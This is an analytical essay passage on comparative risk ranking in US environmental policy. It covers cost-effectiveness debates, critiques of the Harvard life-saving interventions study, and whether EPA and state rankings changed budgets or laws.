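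In 2001, Keith Florig, Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff and their colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published a method for ranking risks. Experts define the hazards and describe each one on a standard summary sheet, and citizens do the ranking. The method was partly a response to the ranking projects of the previous decade, which had used different categories and had rarely checked whether another group would reach the same result.

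To test the method, the team invented a middle school and wrote a sheet on each of 22 hazards its students faced, including school bus accidents, infectious diseases, radon, asbestos and lightning. The sheets were meant to give people who disagreed about a ranking the same facts to start from. Each one gave the expected number of deaths and injuries, along with qualities that psychometric research had found to matter, such as how many students one event could kill, how well scientists understood the hazard, and how much students or parents could control it.

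Participants ranked the hazards in two ways. In the first, they read the sheets and ordered the hazards by overall judgment. In the second, they said how much weight each quality deserved, and the researchers calculated the ranking those weights implied. For example, someone might rank lightning above bus accidents but also say that the expected number of deaths matters most. If the sheets showed more deaths from buses, the two rankings would conflict and the person could reconsider. Participants did this both alone and in groups, where they discussed their reasons.

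The main published test, by Kara Morgan and colleagues in 2001, involved 218 people. The two kinds of ranking agreed reasonably well, for both individuals and groups. Different people and groups produced similar rankings, even when they disagreed about which qualities mattered most. Agreement was weaker for a set of hazards chosen because their qualities varied more widely. Most participants were satisfied with the process and its results.

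These 218 participants were professional risk managers, used to thinking about probabilities, and may have agreed more readily than a cross-section of the public would. They also had no stake in the outcome, since no child attended the school and nobody would lose money over the ranking. The test shows that informed people can rank unlike hazards fairly consistently, but not that the neighbors of a real waste site would accept the experts' summary sheet. Their distrust of official figures may be part of the dispute.

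In 2004, Henry Willis and colleagues extended the method to environmental hazards and added ecological damage to the summary sheets. Willis and Russell Lundberg later applied it to ten homeland security hazards, including natural disasters, terrorist attacks and industrial accidents.

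## Does a mismatch between risk and effort show that priorities are wrong?

Even if citizens and experts agreed on a ranking of risks, an agency would not know where to spend its money. The EPA Science Advisory Board argued that if limited resources go to lower-priority problems at the expense of higher-priority ones, society will face needlessly high risks. That is true only if the same money would have reduced risk more when spent on the higher-priority problems. The 1987 task force could not say whether it would, because its study excluded the cost and difficulty of reducing the 31 risks.

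### What the next $10 million buys

Hammitt argued that ranking risks is neither necessary nor sufficient for getting the most risk reduction out of a budget. Spending should instead depend on marginal cost-effectiveness, the amount of risk removed by the next dollar spent on a problem. Hammitt illustrated this with a graph of three unnamed risks. The figures in this table are invented but follow the same pattern.

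| Problem | Deaths a year now | Deaths prevented by the next $10 million | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 5 | $2 million |
| B | 400 | 2 | $5 million |
| C | 100 | 20 | $500,000 |

An official who tackles the worst problem first will give the $10 million to A, which kills ten times as many people as C. That will prevent 5 deaths, but giving the money to C would prevent 20. The right order for new money is C, A, B.

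That order holds only for the next $10 million. Suppose C's cheap fixes then run out, so that a second $10 million there would prevent only 4 deaths. A is now the better choice, and an official with $20 million should split it evenly between C and A, preventing 25 deaths. The official should keep funding whichever problem offers the largest reduction in risk for the next dollar. Some large risks may end up with small budgets because nobody knows a good way to reduce them, so even an agency that spent its money perfectly could show a mismatch between risk and effort.

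The size of a risk still matters, because it limits what any program can achieve. In the example, no amount of money spent on C could prevent more than 100 deaths a year. The 1987 cancer group estimated that underground storage tanks caused less than one cancer a year. If that was roughly right, the EPA could not justify a large tank program by the cancers it would prevent, even if the repairs were cheap. It would need another reason, such as protecting groundwater.

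Ranking risks can also be a reasonable shortcut. If $10 million removed 1 percent of any problem, it would prevent 10 deaths from A, 4 from B and 1 from C, so ranking the problems by size would give the right order for spending. In Hammitt's terms, the shortcut works when the largest risks also fall fastest as spending rises, which tends to happen when reducing people's exposure to each risk costs about the same. The EPA's list gave little reason to expect similar costs. The agency could get lead out of gasoline by regulating refiners, but reducing radon meant persuading millions of householders to test and repair their homes.

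Ranking actions would avoid both the shortcut and the problem that a risk's rank depends on how people group the list. But analysts would need to know how well each control works, what it costs and whether it makes some other risk worse, and the EPA often lacked good data even on the risks themselves.

Analysts who use a stand-in for what they care about can at least check it as they learn more. Hammitt gives the example of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer. From 1974, scientists judged the danger from CFCs by the global average loss of ozone. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole showed that losses varied by season and place much more than they had thought, so the average was a poor guide to how much ultraviolet light reached people and wildlife. Analysts switched to measuring chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere. Analysts who rank risks by size similarly need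 to check the ranking against what spending achieves.

### Why a low risk does not justify a cut

The 1987 rankings measured residual risk. Suppose, again with invented figures, that two problems each cause 50 deaths a year despite the programs that control them. Without its program, the first problem would cause 60 deaths a year and the second would cause 2,000. A ranking by residual risk rates the two problems equally. That is reasonable when officials are deciding where to add money, because neither program can prevent more than 50 further deaths a year. But closing the first program would cause 10 more deaths a year, while closing the second would cause 1,950 more.

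If officials knew the inherent risk, they would see the danger of closing the second program, but they still could not judge whether to trim it. If the program's last $10 million prevents only one death, moving it to problem A in the table, where it would prevent five, would save four lives on balance. If the last $10 million prevents 100 deaths, the same transfer would lead to 95 more deaths on balance. Officials need to know the marginal effect of the money when they cut a program, just as they do when they expand one.

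People who set priorities also need to know whether the benefit lasts after the spending stops. Removing contaminated soil from a site has a lasting benefit, but a water treatment plant works only while someone runs it. Controls on active waste sites also work only while they continue, so the EPA had less room to cut spending there than at abandoned sites.

Shifrin warned in *Not by Risk Alone*, a 1992 note in the Yale Law Journal, that budgeting by "worst first" could crowd out other things a good budget should consider. These include the cost of changing agendas, scientific uncertainty, the fair distribution of risk, and how different ways to reduce a risk compare.

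### Morgenstern's case for shifting money anyway

Morgenstern conceded that the EPA could not be certain that paying more attention to high risks would improve on what it was already doing. He strongly suspected that it would, for two reasons, but admitted that his office had not done the analysis to support them.

The first was diminishing returns. A program's early actions are usually its most cost-effective, so an extra dollar achieves less in a program that has spent heavily for years. The second was that the first steps against any large risk are probably very good value, even where ordinary regulation would not work. He had in mind research, public education and preparing new laws.

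Morgenstern needed both assumptions. Diminishing returns within one program don't show how it compares with another. In the invented example, C's returns could fall steadily for a long time and still be better than B's. The case for choosing the neglected problem also depends on the claim that first steps are good value in absolute terms, which is harder to support than diminishing returns.

The principle of diminishing returns doesn't hold when a program needs a minimum amount of money to achieve anything. Shifrin called this a loss of critical mass and gave the EPA's research on pollution prevention as an example. Officials routinely described it as a top priority, but the 1991 budget request was $11.3 million, less than the cost of cleaning up one of the failed recycling plants on the Superfund list. If a research program is too small to produce results, the first dollars spent on it are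 the least useful, and a slight increase may be wasted too. This is a problem for the Science Advisory Board's advice to move money toward high risks in small, consistent steps, because some neglected programs may need either a large increase or none.

The second assumption fails if somebody else has already taken the cheap first steps. For example, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) was already responsible for workers' exposure to chemicals, so the first dollar the EPA spent there was not the first the country had spent. First steps can also achieve little if people don't act on them, as when someone reads a leaflet about radon but doesn't test the house or fix the problem.

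The assumptions look strongest for problems that no agency had taken on and that people could reduce with known methods. Radon in homes came closest to fitting this description, although the public's lack of interest was an obstacle. The assumptions look weaker for consumer products, which already had their own federal agency.

### Driesen's objection

Driesen (2001), in *Getting Our Priorities Straight*, questioned whether anyone had shown that the government's priorities were wrong. Driesen, a law professor at Syracuse University, was mainly answering two legal scholars, Stephen Breyer and Cass Sunstein. They had pointed out that some regulations cost far more than others for each life saved, and that the EPA's experts disagreed with how it allocated its effort. Driesen replied that the reformers had found outcomes they considered inefficient and inferred that somebody had set priorities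 badly.

Driesen separated three things that people mean by setting priorities:

- **Ordering** is deciding what to do first. Superfund's list of the most dangerous waste sites is an example.
- **Selection** is deciding what to do at all, such as which pollutants to regulate.
- **Allocation** is deciding how much time or money each task gets.

How much effort people put into a problem is often a poor guide to how important they think it is. A lawyer may spend more time on an antitrust case than on a simple divorce because the antitrust case is harder, while caring equally about both clients. Results can mislead as well. A student who fails a course may have studied hard and still not understood it. An agency may give the most harmful pollutant top priority and then have a court block its rule.

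Driesen applied this to Superfund. Federal spending on Superfund exceeds federal spending on clean air because the government pays to clean up many waste sites and then tries to recover the money. Under the Clean Air Act, it mostly writes rules, and companies pay to comply. When private spending is included, the country spends far more on clean air than on Superfund. An agency's budget therefore partly reflects who pays for the work.

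This is a serious problem for the 1987 comparison, which looked only at the EPA's own effort, but it doesn't explain the whole mismatch. No federal rule made homeowners reduce radon, so the EPA's low effort on radon was not offset by heavy private spending under federal rules. Reilly's 1990 forecast used the broader measure that Driesen preferred, the whole country's spending on pollution control, and most of the forecast increase was for cleaning up land. Much of the new money was therefore going to problems that the EPA's experts had ranked fairly low.

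Driesen's other main argument was that private money is not a single pool. The government can order a chemical company to control its own pollution, but it can't order the company to spend the same money on safer cars or childhood vaccinations, even if that would save more lives. If the EPA relaxes the rule, the company keeps the money. The official in the invented example had $10 million to give to A, B or C, but a regulator who cancels a $10 million rule on B gets no money to spend on C.

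This limits what anyone can conclude from a table of costs per life saved, but cost-effectiveness can still help regulators decide which rules to work on. Suppose an agency has enough staff to write one of two rules this year, and each will cost industry $10 million. If one would prevent 2 deaths and the other 20, the agency has a good reason to start with the second. No money moves between companies, but the agency can use its staff for either rule. Driesen allowed that Congress and the EPA could consider costs and benefits when they set schedules. He objected that reformers wanted to use such analysis to decide how strict each rule should be, which would also take up staff time, so the agency could write fewer rules.

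Driesen also saw no reason to expect every rule to cost the same per life saved. The law holds people responsible for the harm they cause, and some harms are more expensive to remedy than others. Agencies are also sometimes more lenient with companies that a strict rule would bankrupt.

There is some evidence that the public would accept unequal costs per life saved. Hammitt describes a national survey by Maureen Cropper and Uma Subramanian, in which people chose between hypothetical programs that saved different numbers of lives. The typical respondent preferred a program to reduce radon in homes over a ban on workplace smoking or on pesticides on fruit only if the radon program saved twice as many lives. In some other comparisons, 30 to 40 percent of respondents preferred a program that saved 20 to 100 times fewer lives than the alternative. They cared about whether people could control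 the risk, whether the funding was fair, and whether the program was a proper job for government. A two-to-one preference could justify moderate differences in cost, but not paying a thousand times as much to save a life in one program as in another.

Driesen concluded that nobody knew whether the country had a serious problem with its priorities, because the critics had not examined how Congress and agencies order, select and fund their tasks.

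### Five hundred ways to save a life

The best-known attempt to compare actions came from the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, where Tammy Tengs, John Graham and several colleagues wrote *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995). They collected published economic analyses of 587 measures that reduce the chance of premature death, and worked out the net cost of each per year of life saved. Some were medical, such as vaccination and advice on quitting smoking. Others prevented fatal injuries or controlled toxic substances.

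The cost per year of life saved ranged from zero or less, for measures that saved more money than they cost, to $99 billion. Toxin control was the least cost-effective of the three groups. In a second study, published in 1996, Tengs and Graham narrowed the list to 185 measures with national data. They calculated that by redistributing the money, the country could save 60,200 more lives a year for the same spending, or save the same number of lives for $31.1 billion less. Graham called the existing pattern of spending "statistical murder".

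For example, according to an account of the research written for the National Center for Policy Analysis, a think tank, controlling radioactive emissions from plants that refine phosphorus cost $2.8 million a year and saved at most one life a decade. At one life a decade, that is $28 million per life. The study's figure was $5.4 million per year of life, which means that the life saved was counted as only about five years.

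*Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (Heinzerling, 2002) disputed both the calculation and Graham's use of it. Heinzerling, a law professor at Georgetown University, had opposed Graham's nomination to run the White House office that reviews regulations, so she was not a neutral critic. But her main objection was factual, and readers could check it against the original studies.

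Of the 185 measures in the second study, 90 were environmental controls that would have been the EPA's job, and the EPA had put only 11 of them into effect. The agency had never proposed the measure that would have cost $99 billion per year of life, controlling chloroform from paper mills. Another 31 were bans on asbestos products. The EPA had never banned ten of those products, and a court had overturned its bans on the other 21. The country can't save lives by moving money away from measures that nobody is spending money on.

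Tengs answered that the study had assumed no implementation for just 20 of the 185 measures. She said experts believed some controls were partly in use even though the EPA had never required them. Heinzerling calculated that the study must have assumed that at least 59 environmental rules were at least partly in effect, although the EPA had never issued them. She thought it implausible that companies would voluntarily adopt controls this expensive, and she seems right about the most expensive ones. The published study did not list its assumption for each measure, so outsiders could not work out how far the total of 60,200 would fall.

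The rules that never took effect also count against the claim that regulators ignored cost, because agencies had often rejected them when the costs seemed to exceed the benefits. The most expensive rules on the list are therefore partly ones that agencies screened out as poor investments. Morgenstern said the EPA did this kind of screening when it compared the cost per cancer case of its proposed rules.

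The list also contained duplicates. The first study included two estimates for controlling arsenic from glass plants, $2.3 million and $51 million per year of life saved. If estimates for one measure can differ by a factor of 22, a gap of that size between two different measures may mean little.

Most of the possible gains came from outside the EPA. More than half came from medicine and about 5 percent from toxin control. Reallocating money within the EPA would have produced less than 2 percent. If that share applies to the number of lives saved, it is fewer than about 1,200 a year, which would still be worthwhile but is far below 60,200. The unused environmental rules still matter to the larger figure, because the study's reallocation could have moved money from them to medical measures, and without that money fewer extra lives could be saved.

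Tengs told the Senate that she and Graham had neither analyzed the output of the regulatory system nor implied that they had. Graham had been less careful in 1999, when he told senators about the 60,000 lives and then said that a smarter regulatory system could give the public more protection at less cost. The research supports the narrower claim that the United States could save many more lives by giving people cheap medical care and preventing injuries.

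Part of the dispute was about which benefits to count. The studies left out nonfatal illness and damage to ecosystems. They also discounted future years of life at 5 percent a year, so a year of life 42 years from now counted as about an eighth of a year. This lowers the value of preventing cancer, which usually develops long after exposure.

Tengs defended discounting with a standard argument. If money can earn interest and a future life counts as much as a present one, it always seems better to invest the money and save more lives later, so the spending never happens. Heinzerling replied that people cannot postpone pollution control this way, because exposure now will cause deaths that later spending cannot prevent. Her reply is persuasive for pollutants that do lasting damage, but it doesn't settle how to compare controls on those pollutants with measures that save lives immediately.

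Tengs's unpublished dissertation found only one large opportunity to save lives through toxin control, which was getting people to reduce radon in their homes with help from cheap loans or tax breaks. Most of the other cost-effective toxin controls it identified were already in place. Heinzerling thought this showed how narrow the method was, since it would turn the EPA from regulating polluters to encouraging people to caulk their basements. But radon was also at or near the top of the EPA staff's own 1987 list of neglected risks. The size of the risk and the return on spending both supported doing more about radon, which is better evidence than either alone. This does not show that the other neglected problems would have been equally good investments.

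### The debate in Annapolis

In November 1992, Resources for the Future, the research group where Adam Finkel worked, brought supporters and opponents of risk ranking together for three days in Annapolis, Maryland. EPA officials described their plans for risk-based planning, and critics presented other ways to set priorities. Finkel and Dominic Golding edited the papers into Resources for the Future's *Worst things first?* (1994). Finkel and Golding (1993) had already described the alternatives in *Alternative paradigms*, an article for the agency's own EPA Journal.

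Some of the objections were already familiar. According to Resources for the Future's description of the book, participants worried about whether anyone could tell which risks were bigger and how to compare "cancers and whales". Others thought ranking problems was an intellectual exercise when the country needed solutions. All three alternatives developed this last objection.

The biologist Barry Commoner argued for pollution prevention, which means changing production so that it doesn't create the pollutant at all. Ranking by problem area can undervalue this because one change may reduce risks in several areas. Suppose that replacing a solvent costs $10 million and prevents 3 deaths among workers, 3 among people who breathe the factory's emissions, and 2 among people who drink contaminated groundwater. An analyst who looks at each problem separately will see at most 3 deaths prevented and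 prefer to spend the money on problem A, where it prevents 5. But replacing the solvent is the better choice because it prevents 8 deaths in total. These figures are invented too, but the EPA's 1987 list did split single chemicals among several headings.

Hammitt's method can account for the solvent because it ranks actions by everything they achieve. Some supporters of prevention went further and in effect made every environmentally damaging activity a priority. But an agency with limited staff still has to decide which factory to start with. A replacement chemical may also have dangers, which someone has to compare with those of the old one.

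Nicholas Ashford, who studied technology and policy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted the government to look for industries where it could prompt new technology. A ranking by cost-effectiveness normally uses the cost of existing methods, but a strict rule may lead companies to invent cheaper ones. Heinzerling similarly argued, in response to the Harvard research, that forecasts tend to overstate the cost of environmental rules for this reason.

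Hammitt worked out when it makes sense to try a new technology. Suppose the EPA has *N* similar waste sites to clean up. The standard method removes a fraction *V* of the risk at each. A new method costs the same and has a probability *P* of removing all the risk, but otherwise removes none. With only one site, the EPA should try the new method if *P* is greater than *V*.

With more sites, the first trial also shows whether the method will work at the rest. If it succeeds, the EPA uses it everywhere and removes *N* sites' worth of risk. If it fails, the EPA has wasted the first site and uses the standard method at the other *N* − 1. The expected result is *PN* + (1 − *P*)(*N* − 1)*V*, compared with *NV* for using the standard method throughout. The trial is worthwhile when:

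*P* > 1 / [1 + *N*(1 − *V*)/*V*]

If the new method has an even chance of working and there are two sites, it is worth trying as long as the standard method removes less than two-thirds of the risk. With ten sites, that threshold rises to 91 percent.

This partly supports Ashford's approach, because a successful technology can spread to many places. But the formula assumes that one trial is enough to show whether a technology works and that a failure harms only the first site. Officials who write a national rule in the hope of a breakthrough may not find out for years whether they were right, and companies have to pay in the meantime. Officials also have to guess which industries are ready to change.

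The sociologist Robert Bullard argued for environmental justice, which gives priority to protecting the communities that bear more than their share of pollution, many of them poor or Black. Donald Hornstein had also objected that rankings neglect how risks are distributed. Environmental justice changes what the agency is trying to achieve, whereas prevention and innovation are mostly ways to reduce more risk.

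Hammitt uses an example to show why analysts cannot simply add fairness to a count of deaths. In one town, each of 1,000 residents has a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying from some hazard. In another town of 1,000, two residents each have a one-in-two chance and everyone else is safe. Both towns expect one death. Most people would think the first town's risk is more fairly shared, but that town has about an 8 percent chance of losing more than two people, which cannot happen in the second. Someone who wants both to spread risk evenly and to avoid large numbers of deaths therefore has to give up some of one aim for the other. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved that this conflict is general.

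Supporters of ranking could reply that officials need risk data to find the communities in the greatest danger. That is a good argument for measuring risk, but it doesn't show that an agency should give top priority to the problem that causes the most total deaths.

The participants generally agreed that there were several legitimate ways to decide how to spend the country's environmental money. The publisher's summary of *Worst Things First?* acknowledges that quantitative risk assessment has surprising limitations for fine-tuning policy. The two sides could sometimes agree on what to do without settling their argument. A union might support replacing the solvent to protect its members, a neighborhood group because the factory is next to their homes, and an economist because it prevents eight deaths for $10 million. Hammitt noted that legislation often passes this way, with people supporting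 the same action for different reasons.

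## Did the rankings change budgets, laws or programs?

The EPA's staff and its Science Advisory Board hoped that ranking risks would lead the government to move money from smaller risks to larger ones. Rankings could also prompt new laws and programs paid for with new money, or help officials and citizens work together. Most of the successes claimed for comparative risk were new programs and better working relationships, and there is much less evidence that anyone moved money.

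### The EPA's own budget

The most encouraging figures come from Gutenson, the EPA analyst. Higher-risk problems accounted for 18 percent of the EPA's proposed budget for 1993 and about 30 percent of the next year's. That would be a very large change for an agency that usually argued over increases and cuts of about five percent.

These are shares of proposed budgets, however, and Congress decides what the EPA can spend. Gutenson cites a talk given in December 1993, two months into the 1994 fiscal year, which was too early to know what the agency would spend that year. The shares also come without dollar amounts, and a share can rise because the rest of the budget shrinks. If an agency spends $1.8 billion of its $10 billion on higher-risk problems and then cuts everything else from $8.2 billion to $4.2 billion, the share rises from 18 to 30 percent with no added spending on those problems.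 A cut that deep is unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the increase.

The definition of "higher-risk" was also broad. Its twelve areas included radon, indoor air, worker exposure and climate change, which the 1987 task force had found neglected, but also drinking water and the common outdoor air pollutants, which the EPA had regulated for years. Congress had expanded the agency's duties on drinking water in 1986 and on outdoor air in 1990, so spending on both might have grown without any ranking. Without a figure for each area, there is no way to tell whether the extra money was for radon or for smog. The 1994 budget was also President Clinton's first, and his administration had its own priorities.

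Gutenson used the figures to ask who decides how the EPA divides its budget, and did not offer them as proof of success.

According to GAO's *Environmental Protection* (1991), the EPA considered how much risk reduction each proposed change to its 1991 budget would gain or lose. It also began a quarterly review to find programs that might need more money during the year. But the staff analyzed changes to the budget, and most of the money was in the base that carried over from year to year. The agency could move up to $1 million, less than 0.1 percent of its operating budget, between parts of a single appropriation without formal approval from Congress. It needed the consent of both Congress and the White House budget office to move money between appropriations.

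Meanwhile, existing laws committed the country to spending far more on waste. The EPA projected, according to GAO, that annual costs related to Superfund would rise from $683 million in 1987 to more than $8 billion by 2000, in 1986 dollars. Repairing and replacing underground tanks would cost another $3.7 billion. Companies and other federal agencies would pay much of this, so the EPA could not have redirected most of it even if its budget had followed the rankings exactly.

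### Washington's clean air law

Mike DiBartolomeis, who directed California's project, said at a meeting that people kept citing Washington State's air legislation as proof that comparative risk worked. He had not seen similar results reported from more recent projects. Gutenson replied in 1997 with a list of accomplishments from 14 states and localities.

Most of the claims come from people who had worked on the projects. Gutenson's office at the EPA paid for the projects, Richard Minard had directed Vermont's, and Ken Jones ran an institute that studied and supported them. Gutenson relied on a 1993 study by Minard and Jones for both Washington and Vermont, so agreement among the three is weak confirmation.

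The Washington law is better documented than most. Minard wrote that the state passed it in response to the Environment 2010 project's high ranking of air pollution. The ranking did reach the state legislature, whose *Final Bill Report ESHB 1028* (1991) notes that citizens and officials from several agencies had independently named air pollution the state's top environmental problem during the project.

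But the bill report begins with the federal Clean Air Act, which Congress had rewritten in 1990. Areas that failed federal air standards now had to adopt controls by set dates or face sanctions, and Washington had 13 such areas. The act also required operating permits for major sources of air pollution, and Washington was one of the few states that did not require them. The state had to create a permit program and expand its testing of car exhaust regardless of what its citizens had ranked first.

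Other parts of the law seem to have been the state's own choice. At least 30 percent of the vehicles bought through state contracts had to run on cleaner fuels, and smoke from burning logging debris had to fall by half by 2000. New wood stoves had to meet stricter limits. The Washington Department of Ecology's *Clean Air Washington* (1996), a fact sheet on the law, adds that large employers in eight counties had to plan to cut trips by employees driving alone by 35 percent.

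The ranking could have helped the law go beyond the federal minimum, though some of its measures would also have helped the state meet federal standards. Wood stoves, fireplaces and outdoor burning produced about 30 percent of Washington's air pollution. Governor Gardner had requested the bill, and Environment 2010 was his project. The ranking may therefore have built support for a law he wanted anyway.

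The law raised new money by adding a clean air charge of $2.25, later $2, to the annual registration of most vehicles. A high ranking had helped to justify the state air program, but voters still abolished the charge by initiative in 1999. Until then, the account that received the charge had provided nearly half of the program's funding. The Washington Department of Ecology expected to lose about $11.7 million in that two-year budget, although legislators were considering replacing most of it.

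Washington's air improved, and by 2005 all 13 areas met the federal standards. The Washington Department of Ecology's *Air Quality* page credits federal, state and local efforts together. The ranking's contribution cannot be separated from the effect of the federal deadlines.

Jones found that even Washington State did not move resources from a low-risk problem to a high-risk one. Seattle, which ran its own project, did not either. Leaders in both places had used their political influence to adjust priorities after the ranking. The closest thing to a budget effect was in how Washington made cuts. Minard wrote in Resources that when money was short, the state's ecology department used what it had learned to choose the cuts that would do the least harm, whereas agencies more often cut every program equally. He gave no amounts.

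### Indoor air in Hawaii and Vermont

Hawaii has the clearest link between a ranking and a law. In the Hawaii State Legislature's *Act 234* (1994), lawmakers wrote that "national and local risk-ranking polls" of scientists and concerned citizens placed indoor air very high among unmet environmental health needs. They cited this as a reason for creating an indoor air program in the state's health department. Unlike Washington, Hawaii faced no federal deadline on indoor air, so the ranking is a more convincing cause of its law.

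The modest program required the health director to give information about indoor air to the people who ran and used public buildings, and to set up a network of agencies to look for problems in them. The director could also help private owners or inspect ventilation systems, but did not have to. The act itself provided no money. *Indoor air quality program* (Hawaii State Legislature, 1994) was still in the state's statutes in 2025, but that does not show how much the program has done. Gutenson also credits Hawaii's project with a statewide program to find and treat children with high blood lead levels.

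Gutenson reports that Vermont's health department started a new indoor air program after the citizens' committee ranked indoor air as the top health risk, but the timing alone does not show that the ranking caused the program. The Environmental Law Institute's *State and Local Indoor Air Quality Programs* (1997), which relied mainly on interviews with officials, found that trouble in particular government buildings and schools had spurred the state's work. Both could have contributed, because officials alerted by a problem building could have used the ranking as a reason to treat it as part of a larger problem.

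### Small grants and better conversations

Gutenson and Jones both report that Ohio's governor, George Voinovich, put $500,000 into environmental education that used the state project's work. The money paid for telling people about risks, and neither Gutenson nor Jones says what it achieved. Jones lists it as an example of agencies shifting resources after a ranking, but nothing suggests that the governor took the money from a lower-ranked problem. Most of Jones's other examples are also new activities.

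Two local projects came closer to setting priorities. In Norfolk, Virginia, a project on the polluted Elizabeth River attracted almost $1 million for work such as monitoring toxic pollution, removing abandoned boats and restoring a tidal wetland. In the Cleveland area, participants ranked the risks and then looked for problems on which no government agency was taking the lead. Jones pointed out that neither project belonged to an environmental agency with existing priorities to defend. Both projects also avoided the hardest choice, because the Norfolk group had decided from the start to clean up the river and the Cleveland group chose work that would not take anything from an existing program.

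Gutenson thought the most valuable result of the projects was the partnerships they created among agencies, universities, companies and residents. Minard wrote in Resources that state employees who had worked together on a project could see, for example, how a waste division's policy on burning used motor oil would affect air and water. He believed this improved management but acknowledged that nobody had tried to measure the benefit. In Maine, the governor asked for a cooperative process to draft an alternative to a proposed ban on clear-cutting, and Jones thought people's experience in the state's ranking project had increased participation.

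These effects are plausible, since people who spend a year studying the same evidence usually get to know one another's work, but they are also easy to claim without proof. Gutenson argued that tracing later actions back to a project was a "fairly meaningless measure of success", because other groups often carried out the ideas and few people remembered where they came from. That may well happen, but an action that can't be traced to a project might have happened without it.

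Supporters' goals had changed too. Jones reports that project managers agreed at a meeting that most projects did not aim to move resources between programs. Yet Vermont's organizers had set out to change the state government's priorities as well as to inform the public. In 1991 Minard called the project's immediate impact "positive but still small" and expected its importance to depend on later budgets.

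### Attempts to change the law

Because the EPA could do little without Congress, some supporters tried to write risk-based priorities into law. The Conservation Foundation drafted a model statute that would have replaced the EPA's separate laws with a single standard of preventing "unreasonable risk" and let the agency divide its budget across all its programs. A Senate bill to make the EPA a cabinet department, S. 2006, would have set up a commission to study such changes. GAO endorsed the study in 1990, but Congress did not enact the bill, and later attempts to create the department also failed.

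Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan introduced the Environmental Risk Reduction Act in 1991 and again in 1993, as S. 110. The bill would have had independent experts advise the EPA on how environmental risks ranked and on the costs and benefits of reducing them, and would have directed the agency to use the results. Jones lists it among five risk bills from 1993 and 1994, none of which became law.

By 1993 Congress was more interested in judging individual regulations than in comparing environmental problems. That year the Senate considered another bill to make the EPA a cabinet department, and voted 95 to 3 to add a requirement for risk and cost analysis of EPA rules. House leaders would not allow a vote on a similar amendment, and in February 1994 the House refused to take up its version of the bill without one.

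Republicans won control of both houses that November. In February 1995 the House passed H.R. 1022, the Risk Assessment and Cost-Benefit Act, by 286 votes to 141. It would have required detailed analyses of major health, safety and environmental rules and opened those analyses to challenge in court. The Senate's bill, S. 343, would also have required agencies to set priorities according to risk. Its supporters tried three times in July 1995 to end debate, but even the last attempt failed, with 58 of the 60 votes needed.

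Opponents feared that the new analyses and lawsuits would delay health protections. The EPA's later experience suggests they had reason to worry. Boyd quotes a 2009 National Academy of Sciences study that found the agency's risk assessment process "bogged down", with some assessments taking decades. The 1995 bills combined an idea that could have led to more action on neglected risks with procedures that would have slowed any action, so a senator who wanted the EPA to do more about radon could reasonably have voted against them.

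Congress did pass a narrower reform in 1996. In 1986 it had told the EPA to regulate 25 more drinking water contaminants every three years, on top of an initial list. The 1996 change dropped the recurring quota and told the agency to choose the contaminants of greatest public health concern. This set priorities by risk within a single program, without requiring anyone to decide whether drinking water mattered more than waste sites.

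### The projects come to an end

The Science Advisory Board tried to update its 1990 work through the Integrated Risk Project. *The role of risk in environmental decision making*, an abstract written during the project, describes four subcommittees that were to produce a single list of risks to health and the environment, along with cost-effective ways to reduce them. The health subcommittee was considering several ways to build its ranking. It could start with a pollutant and estimate the illness it caused, start with national figures on disease and death and work back to possible environmental causes, or start with the sources of pollution and follow their emissions to the people exposed.

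These methods suit somewhat different questions. Working back from disease might reveal harm from a pollutant that nobody had thought to list, but most diseases have many causes, and the environmental share is difficult to isolate. The board's *Toward Integrated Environmental Decision-Making*, published in August 2000, mainly offered a general framework for combining science, economics and public values in decisions. It did not give the EPA a new integrated list to use in its budget.

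A Senate hearing on comparative risk the same year considered New Hampshire's project, which had learned from almost 20 earlier ones. Fifty-five people from business, government, and environmental and health groups had spent eight full days ranking 55 risks. The project's leaders believed that it had contributed to the state's plans on clean air, climate change and mercury. They also admitted that it had failed to stop the kind of mismatch it was meant to prevent. The state was giving enormous attention to MTBE, a gasoline additive, while work on arsenic was only slowly getting under way.

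New projects were already becoming less common. In April 1997 Gutenson's office counted 26 projects under way but only four being planned. The office was also giving states small grants to develop environmental indicators, and New Hampshire later paid for some of its follow-up work with an EPA grant for sustainable development. The EPA stopped supporting comparative risk projects around the turn of the century.

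### What happened to the high-ranked problems

Ozone depletion is the best example of a high-ranked problem that received a strong response. Countries agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to limit the chemicals responsible, and Congress ordered the EPA to phase them out in the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments. But diplomats were already negotiating the treaty before the EPA's staff finished the ranking, so it can't have been a major cause of the response.

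Climate change was in the top group of ecological risks in both the 1987 and 1990 rankings. The EPA did not formally find that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare until 2009, after the Supreme Court ruled that the Clean Air Act covered them. In February 2026, under President Trump, the agency rescinded that finding and its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, arguing mainly that the act did not give it the authority to issue the standards. Court rulings and elections therefore changed the EPA's effort on climate while the risk's ranking stayed the same.

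The Environmental Law Institute found in 1997 that no federal law gave the EPA general authority to regulate indoor air, and Congress has not passed one since. The agency has mostly done research, published advice and helped states, including with grants for radon programs. Most of the state programs the institute studied were also voluntary.

The EPA has done far more about outdoor air, though Boyd cites an estimate that fine particles still cause more than 100,000 premature deaths a year in the United States. Regulating these particles has produced most of the net benefits of the national air quality standards. The EPA was slower with pesticides on food, which ranked third for cancer in 1987. The agency took more than a decade to restrict chlorpyrifos, a common insecticide, after evidence emerged that it harmed the developing brain, and acted only after repeated court orders.

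### Why so little money moved

The EPA's separate laws explain much of this, since they set its duties and deadlines and limited its power to move funds. They can't be the whole explanation, though. Washington State's legislature could rewrite the state's environmental laws and did, but neither the state nor Seattle took money from low-ranked problems to pay for high-ranked ones.

Political support explains the pattern better. People who depend on a program will fight to keep it, while few people organize to demand action on radon. A new program funded with new money is easier to create because it doesn't take anything from an existing one. Washington's vehicle charge, Hawaii's indoor air program and Ohio's education money all avoided a fight with existing programs' supporters. Public opinion also helped keep the laws as they were. At a 1990 GAO symposium, a lawyer for a House committee said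 Congress had to respond to how serious the public thought a problem was. The lawyer's example was a family who blamed a waste site for a relative's cancer and wanted the land restored to its original condition.

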